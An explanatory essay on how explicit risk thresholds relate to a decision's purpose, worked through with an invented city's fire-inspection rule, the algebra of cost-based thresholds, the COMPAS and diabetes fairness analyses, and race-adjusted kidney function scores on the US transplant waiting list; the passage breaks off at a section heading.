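# Risk Thresholds and the Purpose of a Decision: What Explicit Goal Conditions Capture and What They Miss

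## What a goal condition is and how it can miss its purpose

Many decisions depend on whether a number is above or below a set threshold. Lenders refuse applicants whose predicted chance of default is too high. Hospital software pages a nurse when a patient's estimated risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, passes a set level. In the United States, a patient with failing kidneys starts to collect waiting time for a transplant once a measure of kidney function falls to 20. Lawyers, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have asked how much of a decision's purpose such a test can capture. The answer matters for fairness between people, for whether past treatment should count, and for AI systems, which people steer partly by stating objectives for them.

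### A city and its inspectors

Suppose a city has 40,000 rented homes and enough inspectors to visit a few thousand a year. Some homes have a serious fire hazard, such as failing wiring or a blocked exit. The city's data office builds a statistical model that estimates each home's risk of having such a hazard from the building's age, its past violations and its tenants' complaints. The council then adopts a rule to inspect every home whose estimated risk exceeds 30%.

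The *purpose* of the rule is to keep tenants from dying in fires while treating them fairly. It need not be written down, and most councils would struggle to state it completely. The *objective* is the stated aim that staff pursue in place of the purpose, here to find as many hazardous homes as the inspectors can reach. The *goal condition* is the explicit test that a case or an outcome either passes or fails, here whether the risk is above 30%. Part of the purpose can be lost at each step, because a hazard that inspectors find may go unrepaired and a home with a risk below 30% can still burn down.

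The other basic terms come from the same case. A *risk score* is the model's number for one home, say 0.31. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, define it as the expected outcome given the recorded facts. For a yes-or-no outcome that comes to R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), where X is what the city has on file and Y is 1 if the home has a hazard. The *risk threshold* is the value of the score at which the decision changes, here 0.30. A *decision rule* is the whole fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a decision. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe the simplest kind: pick one threshold, do one thing to everyone below it and another to everyone at or above it. (Their version would send an inspector to a home at exactly 30%. The council's would not. Somebody has to choose.)

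In the invented city, a score above the threshold determines the decision. Often such a score only produces a label, which is why Raji and colleagues distinguish the label from the decision. The sepsis alarm, for example, pages a nurse, but the hospital's staff still have to decide what to do.

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. The city cares about fires that hurt people, but those are rare, so the data office trains its model on recorded violations, which are plentiful. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, calls this sort of choice a "target of convenience". The police likewise use arrests as a proxy for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest.

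A bad result does not always mean that a goal condition has missed its purpose. If the city's real purpose in inspecting homes is to collect fines, then a rule that finds the most fines serves that purpose very well, and the complaint should be about the purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against confusing objections to a proxy with objections to the goal, since a better proxy does not help people whom the goal itself harms.

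### Passing a test and maximising a quantity

Under the council's rule, a home scored at 31% gets an inspector and a home scored at 29% does not. If the scores are accurate, 31 of every hundred homes like the first have a hazard, against 29 of every hundred like the second, so the rule treats homes with nearly the same risk differently. It also gives a home at 90% the same single visit as a home at 31%, and does not put the 90% home ahead in the queue.

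If the inspectors had no threshold and were told to find as many hazards as they could, they would sort the homes by score and work down the list until the year's visits ran out. The two homes are close together on that list, so usually both or neither would get a visit. Both would if the visits reached homes at 25%, and neither would if they stopped at 40%. There would still be a cut-off, but it would change with the budget. A tenant at 31% could no longer tell from the rule whether anyone would come, because that would depend on the other homes and on next year's staffing.

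The difference grows when the condition applies to the outcome instead of the case. Suppose the council promises that by December no home will have a risk above 30%. Repairs that take a home from 90% to 35% remove far more danger than repairs that take one from 31% to 29%, but only the latter reduce the number of homes above the limit. Staff who want to show progress will therefore start with the homes at 31%.

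Maximising may be the better approach for a tidy problem, but Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue against relying on it where people are concerned. They think no single number should be the sole objective, because people value different things and no number captures them all. Where there is uncertainty, disagreement or bad faith, they think setting boundaries can hold up better than optimising, unless too many people push at the boundaries. They concede that one number can be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. They assert more than they demonstrate in this memo, but their point about boundaries also applies to the city. Once a goal condition is met, the city can attend to other concerns. An instruction to find as many hazards as possible has no stopping point, and nothing in it rules out waking tenants at midnight to check their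 sockets.

The two approaches need not conflict. A threshold can be set by weighing how bad a wasted visit would be against how bad a missed hazard would be, and it then expresses the quantity in a more convenient form.

### Two senses of equity

The tenant at 29% might call the rule inequitable, and that could mean two quite different things.

The older sense is Aristotle's. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that every law is general, but some matters do not allow a correct general statement. The lawgiver knows this and lays down what holds for most cases. When an exception turns up, equity corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. Aristotle compares this to the leaden rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. He thinks the law needs correcting because of its subject matter, not because the law is at fault.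 In the city, his kind of equity would apply to a home with a score of 12% whose tenant has just phoned to say that the wall is warm and smells of burning, since no councillor who voted for the 30% line wanted the inspector to stay away from that home.

In its modern sense, equity means fairness in the distribution of benefits and burdens. Minow (2021), in *Equality vs. Equity*, describes a popular cartoon of three children of different heights trying to watch a ball game over a fence. The smallest still sees nothing when each child gets one box, but all three can watch when the boxes are handed out according to height. Such tailoring can respond to one person's needs or to a diagnosis of wider disadvantage. Minow doubts that contrasting equality with equity clarifies much, because both words are now used to attack opponents in American politics. People who accept the modern sense of equity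 also disagree about what it requires. Kloumann and Tygert note that some want the same rules for everyone and others want similar results.

A city could satisfy Aristotle's idea of equity by making sensible exceptions to its rule for every unusual case, and still distribute its inspectors unfairly by sending most of them to the neighbourhoods that are best at complaining. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reads Aristotle's equity as ordinary interpretation that allows for the legislator's imperfection but adds nothing to what the legislator wanted. Someone who objects to the distribution may be objecting to what the legislator wanted.

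### Three ways the past can matter

History here means past events that bear on a decision: how the city treated a person or a district, and what it gave or withheld in earlier decisions.

Past treatment may have caused today's risk. Suppose the city sent no inspectors to one poor district for thirty years, the owners let the wiring rot, and the true risk there is now 45%. Mitchell and colleagues call this *societal bias*: data can be accurate and representative and still reflect social arrangements that people have good reason to reject. Whether the accurate number helps the district depends on the decision it is used for. Under the council's rule it brings inspectors, but an insurer would use it to charge the tenants more because of that neglect.

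Past treatment may also have distorted the record. Since no inspectors went to the district, the city has no violations on file there, and a model trained on that file will give the district's homes low scores. This is *statistical bias*, which Mitchell and colleagues define as a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. Courts have the same problem with people they jail before trial, since nobody can observe whether those people would have come to court if released. Raji and colleagues point out that predictions from old data may also overstate present risk when an institution has since adopted a measure that works, for example, if the city rewired half the district last year.

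A single period of neglect can both raise a home's true risk to 45% and keep its score at 12%, so the homes that most need a visit can fall well below the threshold.

The remaining role concerns repair for past wrongs, which doesn't depend on forecasting. Suppose an inspector certified a flat as safe four years ago without going inside, and a fire then injured a child there. The owner has since replaced the wiring. The risk is now correctly estimated at 3%, and the rule correctly excludes the flat from inspection, but the family still has a claim against the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* separates *distributive* justice, which concerns how to share goods among many people, from *corrective* justice, which requires a wrongdoer to repair a wrong done to a particular person. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he owes it back to her even if she had more than her fair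 share to begin with. Her claim rests on what Bill did, so no estimate of her future could establish or cancel it.

Sometimes a person's claim on an institution is that it should let the past go. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial risk tool whose designers changed it so that missed court dates stop counting after a set period, and American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. An old missed date might still help predict a new one, but the designers left it out because of a view about how a person ought to be judged. A time limit is itself an explicit condition, though, so a rule can fairly easily include at least some claims from the past.

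### Why institutions write conditions down

The city could scrap the 30% line and let experienced inspectors go where they think best, but it would lose much of the consistency that a fixed rule provides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justice requires that relevantly similar cases be treated the same way. A fixed rule is the most direct way to do this. Without one, a visit may depend on which inspector picked up the file. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that inconsistent decisions make it hard for people to plan their lives around the institutions they depend on.

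The same authors borrow a distinction from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, and it limits this argument. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because it has no good reason behind it. Writing the condition down helps only with inconsistency. For example, a city that inspected only odd-numbered houses would be consistent but would have no good reason for choosing them.

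*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, with those of standards such as "keep the premises reasonably safe", whose content is set afterwards, when someone applies them to what happened. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to do what a rule requires when they can find out cheaply what that is. For a city with 40,000 homes to sort every year, this is a strong argument for working out the criteria once, in advance. Kaplow also discusses a drawback of rules, which is that they cover some cases they should not and miss others that they should cover. In the city's case, the sound home at 31% gets a pointless visit and the dangerous one at 29% gets none.

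Outsiders can also check a written condition. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) say that regulators need reasonably unambiguous criteria to avoid arbitrary assessments and to let developers know what they must satisfy. They add that criteria that translate a value poorly can leave it unprotected. Still, critics can challenge a bad criterion when it is written down. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent and rarely explained why. If the authorities had been required to state a target, they would have had to defend that ranking or drop it.

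### Three possible gaps

A goal condition can miss its purpose because it is *badly measured*, as with the neglected district that scored 12%. If the score had been right, the rule would have sent the inspectors. Better data or a better proxy would fix this without changing the form of the rule.

The condition may also be *incomplete*, with the right number but a test that leaves out part of the purpose. The city's rule considers only risk, but visiting a very risky home achieves little if the owner is bankrupt and no repair will follow. Raji and colleagues contrast targeting by risk with targeting by benefit. Under the first rule, the city would send an inspector when P(harm without a visit) exceeds the threshold. Under the second, it would send one when P(harm without a visit) − P(harm with a visit) exceeds the threshold. In their view, targeting by risk protects the worst-off and requires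 only an estimate of risk, which is easier to make, while targeting by benefit achieves the most on average when visits are scarce. They object to an institution picking one by accident because a tool for it already existed.

A goal condition can also omit a more basic question. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that a well-known tool for predicting reoffending showed no racial disparity. One could still ask whether the state may lock people up for what they might do. No improvement in the tool's error rates would answer that question, which Narayanan presents as worth debating but does not try to settle.

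The most serious possibility is that no condition written in advance could serve its purpose. Aristotle thought this was true of some matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a modern example from a system that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor filling in the form recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. An extra box for amputations would fix that problem, but the stronger claim is that forms will always need more boxes, and that someone will always need the authority to look beyond the form. A defender of rules can answer that a form doesn't have to be complete, as long as using it leads to fewer bad mistakes than leaving the decision to people, and that we can count those mistakes.

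To tell the gaps apart, it helps to ask first whether a perfectly accurate score would have removed the complaint. If so, the problem was measurement. If not, the next question is whether anyone could have written the missing item into the rule before the case arose. That question is much harder to answer honestly, because an omission nearly always looks like something someone should have foreseen once it has come to light.

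## How a risk threshold is set and when one threshold is enough

The council in the example chose 30% without giving a reason. The city's data does not show how high a risk is too high, so a reason would have to come from what people gain or lose when the inspectors make the right or wrong decision about a home. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a threshold from those gains and losses. The paper is mostly about bail and loans, but the same algebra applies to homes.

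### From costs to a threshold

A home either has a hazard or doesn't, and the city either visits it or doesn't, so there are four possible results, and each needs a value. In the symbols below, the first digit is 1 if the city visits the home and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the home has a hazard and 0 if it doesn't.

- b00 is the benefit of leaving a sound home alone.
- b11 is the benefit of visiting a hazardous home.
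- c10 is the cost of visiting a sound home, a needless visit.
- c01 is the cost of leaving a hazardous home alone, a missed case.

If the home's risk is r, the two options have these expected values:

No visit: b00(1 − r) − c01·r

Visit: b11·r − c10(1 − r)

A visit is at least as good as no visit when r reaches the threshold

t = (b00 + c10) / (b00 + b11 + c01 + c10)

The fraction is what the city has at stake if the home is sound, divided by everything it has at stake. Only the proportions matter, so the council could measure both in pounds, hours or any other unit.

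Suppose right decisions carry no penalty, a needless visit carries a penalty of 1 and a missed hazard a penalty of 4. Then t = 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. For a hundred homes with a risk of exactly 20%, visiting them all means 80 needless visits and visiting none means 20 missed hazards, so the total penalty is 80 either way. The inspectors should visit if the risk is 25%, where the totals are 75 for visiting and 100 for not visiting, but not if it is 15%, where the totals are 85 and 60.

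The threshold moves a long way when the ratio changes:

| A missed hazard is as bad as | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 needless visit | 50% |
| 2 needless visits | 33% |
| 4 needless visits | 20% |
| 9 needless visits | 10% |
| 19 needless visits | 5% |
| 99 needless visits | 1% |

A tenants' union could want a threshold of 5% and a landlords' association one of 50%, even if both accepted the model's scores. They would disagree about how much danger to a tenant should count against inconvenience to the owner and the inspector's time, so better data would not settle the dispute.

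The table also works backwards. A threshold of 30% implies that a missed hazard is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless visit. Few councillors would say that aloud about failing wiring, and yet they voted for it. (They may have had another reason for the number, namely a shortage of inspectors.)

Even a stated ratio can mislead, because it doesn't determine a threshold until someone specifies which quantities it compares. For pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and Goel count the cost of jail for everyone the court detains, including those who would have committed a crime. The threshold is then the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. It is 50% if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, and 25% if it is worth four times the cost. The city's four-to-one ratio gave 20% instead because, in that example, a visit to a hazardous home had no cost.

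### The case for one threshold

Once the council has set the four stakes, it has good reason to use the same threshold everywhere. The value of visiting a home minus the value of not visiting it is S(r − t), where r is the home's risk, t is the threshold and S is the sum of the stakes. A visit therefore adds value if the home's risk is above the threshold and loses value if it is below. No rule can do better than a single threshold, because it selects every visit that adds value and none that loses it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave the same proof for pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, where the court compares each defendant's risk with a fixed cost of detention.

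Suppose the council instead used 15% in the north of the city and 35% in the south. It would visit a northern home at 16% and ignore a southern one at 34%. If it moved a hundred visits from homes like the northern one to homes like the southern one, it would find about 18 more hazards with the same staff. Tenants in the south could also fairly object that their risk has to be twice as high before the council visits.

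A single threshold treats similarly risky people alike, whatever group they belong to. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers on algorithmic fairness had largely overlooked this idea of equality, although people who design risk tools had long followed it. They add that the harms and benefits of a decision often fall within one community. For example, most victims of violent crime know the offender, and a borrower who defaults faces fees and damaged credit. Where that is so, and the harms are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society as a whole is also best for each community.

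Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example in a longer revision of the paper, published under the same title. It concerns screening for diabetes, where in principle everyone could be tested. They used a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk, then applied a screening threshold of 1.5%. By their version of the formula, that threshold makes early treatment worth about 67 times the cost of a test. The rule would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, a clinic would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test worth having and some White patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble, so it is hard to see who would benefit.

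### The cost of equal rates in Broward County

Detention is a harder case than diabetes, because the person in jail would nearly always rather be out. In the 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure what a court would give up by departing from the single threshold. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the newsroom ProPublica had compiled for an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. For a sample of 3,377 black and white defendants, they trained their own model on everything in the file except race to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It predicted slightly better than COMPAS.

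They then imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. For each of three fairness constraints, they looked for the thresholds that met the constraint and prevented the most violent crime. Each constraint required different thresholds for black and white defendants. The table compares the results with those of a single threshold that also detains 30%.

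| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for both groups | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The mechanism is the same as in the north and south of the city. With the total fixed, the court must release a higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it detains to equalise the rates.

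The single threshold also had a drawback. In the paper's analysis, it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The model gave more black defendants high scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests. The conflict between these ways of comparing groups and the question of what an arrest record measures are separate subjects.

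In their 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel returned to the same county and supposed that the right threshold was 25%. To detain black and white defendants who would not reoffend at equal rates, the court would need a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper gives the lower threshold to black defendants, but this must be a slip, because that would widen the gap and the text goes on to describe white defendants as facing too strict a standard. They argue that both groups would be worse off, because the court would jail white defendants it should release and leave black neighbourhoods, where they assume most of the harm would fall, with more people it should have detained.

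These figures deserve some caution because they come from replaying old cases, and no court used any of these rules. The estimates are averaged over a hundred random splits of the data and depend on the 30% detention rate. They also count only what the paper calls "immediate utility", the crimes prevented minus the cost of detention. They include the harm to a family that loses its income while a parent is in jail only as part of one flat cost per detainee, and they leave out any effect on crime ten years later. Under those assumptions, the 9% is a fair estimate of the effect of requiring equal detention rates. The 2017 paper leaves policymakers to decide whether courts should accept that effect, though it points out that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that differ by race.

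It also lists ways to reduce the problem without a second threshold. A court could collect better data to make fewer mistakes, or raise the threshold and detain fewer people of every race. It could also replace jail with supervision in the community, so that a mistake harms the defendant less.

### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that the score is accurate, that the costs are the same for each person, and that a decision affects only the case at hand. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the decision-maker must care only about averages and be able to act on every case above the threshold. Each of these assumptions fails in some settings, and the harm depends on which one fails.

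If a risk score is inaccurate, a single threshold can work like different thresholds for different groups. At the same age and body mass index, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than White Americans, so a score that leaves out race is too low for Asian patients and too high for White patients. In their 2023 revision, Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that a nominal threshold of 1.5% on such a score works like a threshold of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. The clinic would be acting as if undetected diabetes were three times as serious in a White patient as in an Asian patient.

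COMPAS scores, which ignore sex, have the same fault. Women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applies one cut-off to the scores therefore holds women to a stricter standard. Putting sex or race into the score would correct this, but it carries legal risks, and the revision concedes that it could also reduce public trust or encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races.

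Checking the score against results does not fully protect against this kind of failure. The usual check is for *calibration*, meaning that among cases given a risk of 10%, the predicted outcome happens in about 10%. The 2017 paper describes a malicious court with a threshold of 30% and two groups that each reoffend at a rate of 20%. The court uses the full file to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains those at 40%. It ignores the file for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but no white defendant is detained. Careless design could have the same effect, so an auditor needs to know which facts went into the score as well as whether it is calibrated.

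When the harms being weighed differ between people, the same formula gives different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is the only carer for her children. Jailing her does more harm than jailing someone without children, so her threshold should be higher. In the city, a missed hazard does more harm where a tenant can't get out of bed unaided, so that home's threshold should be lower. An institution can write some of these differences into its rule. It can also let staff make exceptions, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept in their 2017 paper as long as staff discretion doesn't introduce bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a more contentious possibility, that if detaining black defendants did more social harm on average than detaining white defendants, this might justify different thresholds for the two groups.

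Using a single threshold requires caring only about average results. A cautious official may prefer a modest but guaranteed result to a gamble with a better average, and might reasonably depart from a simple threshold if the model's predictions are much less certain for some groups than for others.

Effects beyond the individual case weaken the argument most, because the proof adds up the value of each decision separately. With infectious disease, the value of treating one person depends on who else gets treated. In lending, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The 2017 paper similarly suggests that lending preferentially to minorities could make up for past under-investment in their communities. A bank that applies the same default-risk threshold to every applicant would never discover these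 benefits, since it looks at one loan at a time and the benefits may reach the borrower's children.

This is a large concession, because loans, school places and jail terms all shape what people can do later, and they are also the decisions people most often call unfair. A defender of the single threshold can reply that long-run effects are hard to estimate, and that anyone free to appeal to them can justify almost any pair of thresholds. That seems right as a warning about evidence, but it doesn't restore the proof. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the better reply that long-run effects don't support equal error rates either. A lender who wants to spread wealth should work out which loans would do that, and there is no reason to expect those loans to equalise error rates.

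### Too few inspectors

The remaining assumption is that the institution can act on every case above the threshold. Suppose the council adopts the four-to-one ratio and a threshold of 20%. 6,000 homes score above it, but the inspectors can visit only 4,000. If finding hazards is all that matters, the city does best by starting with the riskiest homes and stopping when the visits run out, perhaps at a risk of 30%.

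Although there is a reasonable explanation for the 30% threshold, someone who saw only the rule would infer that the council considers a missed hazard only 2.3 times as bad as a needless visit. They could not tell from the number alone which explanation is true. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every limit on how many people a court detains, there is one level of harm that, if assigned to each detention, would lead to the same rule. A council that wants to be honest about its values should therefore publish both thresholds, the 20% that reflects its values and the 30% that its resources allow. It should also report that it will not visit the 2,000 homes with risks between the two, even though they meet its own standard for a visit.

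Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, build a method around this situation. They insist on one threshold for everyone because American law forbids, for instance, test cut-offs in hiring that differ by race or sex. Their method first finds the threshold an institution would prefer if it had no limit. To do so it minimises a weighted sum:

α × (share of true cases missed) + β × (share of other cases needlessly treated) + γ × (gap between groups in the share of true cases caught)

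It then finds the threshold that would just use up the available capacity, and adopts the higher of the two. Singh and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, putting more weight on missed cases never raises the final threshold, and neither does adding capacity. They also identify a critical level of capacity below which changing the weights α, β and γ does not change any decision.

Experiments with data on income, reoffending and diabetes, three kinds of model and 36 combinations of weights measured how often an institution's capacity to act determines its risk threshold. When the institution could act on 25% of cases, capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 runs. Raising capacity from 10% to 30% of cases roughly doubled the share of true cases caught, from about 26% to 53%.

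The 80.8% figure depends heavily on the weights tried. With a weight of 0.5 on missed cases, capacity determined the threshold in only 32% of runs, and with a weight of 3 it always did. This is expected, because an institution that worries a lot about missing cases will want to act on more people than it can reach. The method also has a flaw. When capacity binds, the higher of the two thresholds need not be the best one within the limit, because the gap between groups can rise and fall as the threshold moves, and a still higher threshold might score better.

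The weights also need care, because they apply to the share of hazardous homes missed and the share of safe homes visited, not to the number of errors. If 10% of homes have a hazard, and we ignore the gap between groups, equal weights treat one missed hazard as being as bad as nine needless visits, and the preferred threshold is 10%. If half of all homes had a hazard, the same weights would give a threshold of 50%. A committee that chose equal weights because they looked neutral would be making a strong value judgment, and that judgment would change with each city's hazard rate.

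### More than one aim

So far the city's only goal has been to find hazards at a reasonable cost. Suppose it also wants to do more for the district that it neglected for thirty years, and counts each visit there as having an added benefit equal to a quarter of the loss from a needless visit. With the four-to-one ratio, the threshold in that district falls from 20% to 15%, while the rest of the city stays at 20%. Both thresholds come from the same formula, which now includes one more value judgment.

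The 2023 revision of "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" gives much more attention than the 2018 version to cases where one threshold is not enough. The 2018 abstract recommended treating similarly risky people similarly as "often preferable" to the formal definitions of fairness, though "not universally applicable". The 2023 abstract drops that recommendation and asks designers to weigh each policy's consequences in context. Corbett-Davies and colleagues still argue for a single threshold, but only where people agree about the costs and one decision does not affect another. They suggest that such agreement may be uncommon.

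For other cases they use the idea of a *Pareto-efficient* rule, meaning that no available alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Their example is a college with limited places that wants a student body that is well prepared and diverse. They prove that when members of an admissions committee disagree only about how to weigh those aims against each other, every efficient rule applies a threshold within each group, and the thresholds may differ between groups. Within a group, the stronger applicant still gets in first. The committee cannot use the proof to choose a pair of thresholds, just as the council could not use the original formula to work out how bad a missed hazard is.

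The revision has not softened towards fairness constraints in general. In a simulation with a million imaginary applicants and places for a quarter of them, Corbett-Davies and colleagues imposed five definitions of fairness that rest on cause and effect. Each led to a class that was both less prepared and less diverse than the college could have had. They do allow that simpler constraints, such as equal admission rates, can sometimes be efficient when places are scarce and aims compete. In 2018 the claim was that constraints of this sort typically cost every group something once the groups' risks differ. (The revision also corrects a detail. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 now reoffend about 55% of the time and men about 65%, where the earlier text had under 50% and over 60%.)

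Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a broader result. They consider a decision-maker who wants to maximise some return and also do well on a fairness score calculated from each group's average benefit. The score can reward equality between groups or improving the position of the worst-off group. In every such case, the efficient rules apply a threshold within each group. This holds however an engineer builds the system, so auditors can work out the best available combinations of return and fairness and see how far a real system falls short of them.

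Removing the group label from the data does not necessarily prevent separate thresholds. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing learning algorithm on American census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The algorithm was not given the protected characteristic. Even so, a solution with a small gap between groups had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, presumably by using other facts that correlate with membership. They call this a single observation and expect it to hold more widely. If it does, a legal ban on separate thresholds will catch institutions that set them explicitly but may miss those whose software produces them without being told to.

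Their theorem also has the unpleasant consequence that some efficient rules select the people *below* a threshold. Wilms and Heitz construct an example with two groups and a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and does equal harm to those who don't. The hospital gains 1 when it treats a sick patient and loses 0.5 when it treats a healthy one, so without a fairness constraint it would treat everyone whose probability of disease is above 33%. If it must also narrow the gap between the groups' average benefit, then up to a point it loses least by raising the threshold for the worse-off group to 42% and treating everybody in the better-off group, including people whom the treatment will probably harm. To narrow the gap further, the hospital starts to leave out the patients in the better-off group who are most likely to be sick, because they have the most to gain and excluding them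 lowers the group's average fastest.

No one who asked for fairness between the groups would have wanted that. The hospital could rule it out by requiring that the patients most likely to be ill come first within each group. The hospital could still bring the gap to zero, but in the example its return would be considerably lower.

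## When the score measures the wrong thing: the US kidney waiting list

The case for a single threshold assumed that the score was accurate. For more than twenty years, American hospitals estimated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients a higher, healthier-looking score than other patients with the same blood test result. The transplant system applied the same threshold to every patient, so many Black patients began to collect waiting time later than they should have. Since 2023, the system has tried to restore the lost time.

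### The threshold and the clock

Kidneys filter waste out of the blood at a speed called the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), given in millilitres per minute. A falling rate means the kidneys are failing. Measuring the rate directly is difficult, so laboratories calculate an *estimated GFR* (eGFR) from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The eGFR describes the patient's kidneys now, not the chance of some later event, so it isn't strictly a risk score, but a threshold on it works in the same way as a threshold on a risk score.

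The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) maintains the national waiting list, and a private non-profit organisation, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has managed it under a federal contract. The court opinion in FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* quotes the OPTN's rule for adults, which starts the clock on the earliest of these dates:

- the date of registration, if the patient's GFR is already 20 or below
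- the date after registration when it falls to 20 or below
- the date when the patient began regular dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood

Each day of waiting time adds 1/365 of a point to a patient's score, and waiting time is the main factor in ranking the patients who could use a particular kidney.

A patient whose eGFR is too high to qualify for waiting time still has a chance of a transplant, because waiting time begins with dialysis anyway. But the patient loses the months or years they could have accrued before then, and perhaps the chance of a transplant before needing dialysis. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) puts five-year survival on dialysis at about 41%.

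### How 18 became 20.9

The first widely used equation came from a 1999 study called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD). It included race, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. Muscle produces creatinine, so a given level in the blood would then be a less worrying sign. Obayemi and colleagues call this a misconception without evidence behind it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment partly to studies with few Black patients. Later equations kept it all the same. The MDRD equation raised a Black patient's result by 21% and its main successor by 16%. (Summaries often give a range of 16 to 18%, as does HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.)

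Suppose two registered patients, one Black and one White, have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The White patient's result is 18, so the clock starts. The Black patient's result is 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so the clock will not start until the unadjusted figure falls to 20 ÷ 1.16, or about 17.2. A patient who loses 2 points of kidney function a year takes 1.4 years to fall from 20 to 17.2. With the 21% adjustment, the figure must fall to 16.5, which takes 1.7 years. Obayemi and colleagues cite an earlier modelling estimate of a median delay of 1.9 years. In effect, the system had a threshold of 20 for most patients and about 17 for Black patients, although only the 20 was written in the rule.

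Dexter Welch, the plaintiff in the court case, had a blood test in September 2011 that gave a score of 23 with the race adjustment and 19 without it. He began dialysis in 2018 and his hospital registered him in 2019, but his waiting time was counted from his first day of dialysis. In HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, the nephrologist Pranav Garimella says that laboratory reports typically gave both numbers, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. A patient's doctor could often have seen the lower figure on the same page.

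None of this proves that 18 was the first patient's true rate. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that the usual estimates were a poor match for directly measured kidney function. They also found that patients reached the threshold sooner without the race adjustment, as the arithmetic implies. Obayemi and colleagues report that some specialists regarded dropping race as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others saw no scientific merit in a yes-or-no race variable that ignored ancestry and social circumstances. In 2021 a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race.

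UNOS later pointed out that the old formulas offered only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for people of mixed race. The average difference in creatinine may have been real, but hospitals applied it in full to every patient they recorded as Black, which could delay someone near the threshold by years.

### A correctly applied threshold

The OPTN had set the threshold at 20 and left others to choose the equation. A hospital that recorded 20.9 and did not start the patient's waiting time was following the rule. An auditor who compared every registration with the threshold would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in how laboratories calculated the number.

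*Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* (Riley, 2026) reports that in September UNOS sought to escape a proposed class action by arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. Whether or not this works as a legal defence, it describes the gap in the policy well. The choice of equation affects who qualifies as much as the choice of threshold does. When the OPTN banned race-based formulas in 2022, it raised the effective threshold for Black patients from about 17 to about 20 without changing the 20 in its rule.

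### Spending as a proxy for sickness

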